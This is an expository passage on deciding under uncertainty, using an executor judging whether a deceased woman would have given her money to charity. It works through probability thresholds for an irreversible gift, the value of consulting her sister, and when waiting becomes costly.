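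The executor must also have reason to believe the probability. A model's 95% estimate may depend on an assumption that the record doesn't support. Suppose the chance that Ana would have chosen the charity is 95% if she was weak-willed about meat and 40% if she was only being polite. Only the first figure meets the 90% threshold for the irreversible gift. The executor should act only if the probability meets the action's threshold under every assumption that still seems reasonable. By that rule, the papers justify telling the family that Ana may well have preferred the charity, but not giving the money away.

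The executor should then consider asking someone. Suppose the verdict is 85% likely to be correct, so an irreversible gift isn't yet worth making, because 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5. Ana's sister knew her well, and would confirm a correct verdict 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If she says yes, the probability rises to 96% and the executor can go ahead, but if she says no, it falls to 59% and the executor should wait. Averaged over both answers, asking is worth 4.1 points, so it is a good idea if it causes less trouble than that. If the person is alive, they are almost always the one to ask, and the chance that a patient will wake up next week is a strong reason to put off any treatment choice that can wait.

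Waiting helps only while the delay does little harm. If the family will lose its home next month, leaving the money in the bank amounts to deciding against them. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the executor should follow the more likely verdict, even if its probability is only 55%. If nobody can defend any probability, the executor can limit regret by splitting the money evenly, unless the family needs the whole sum to keep its home.
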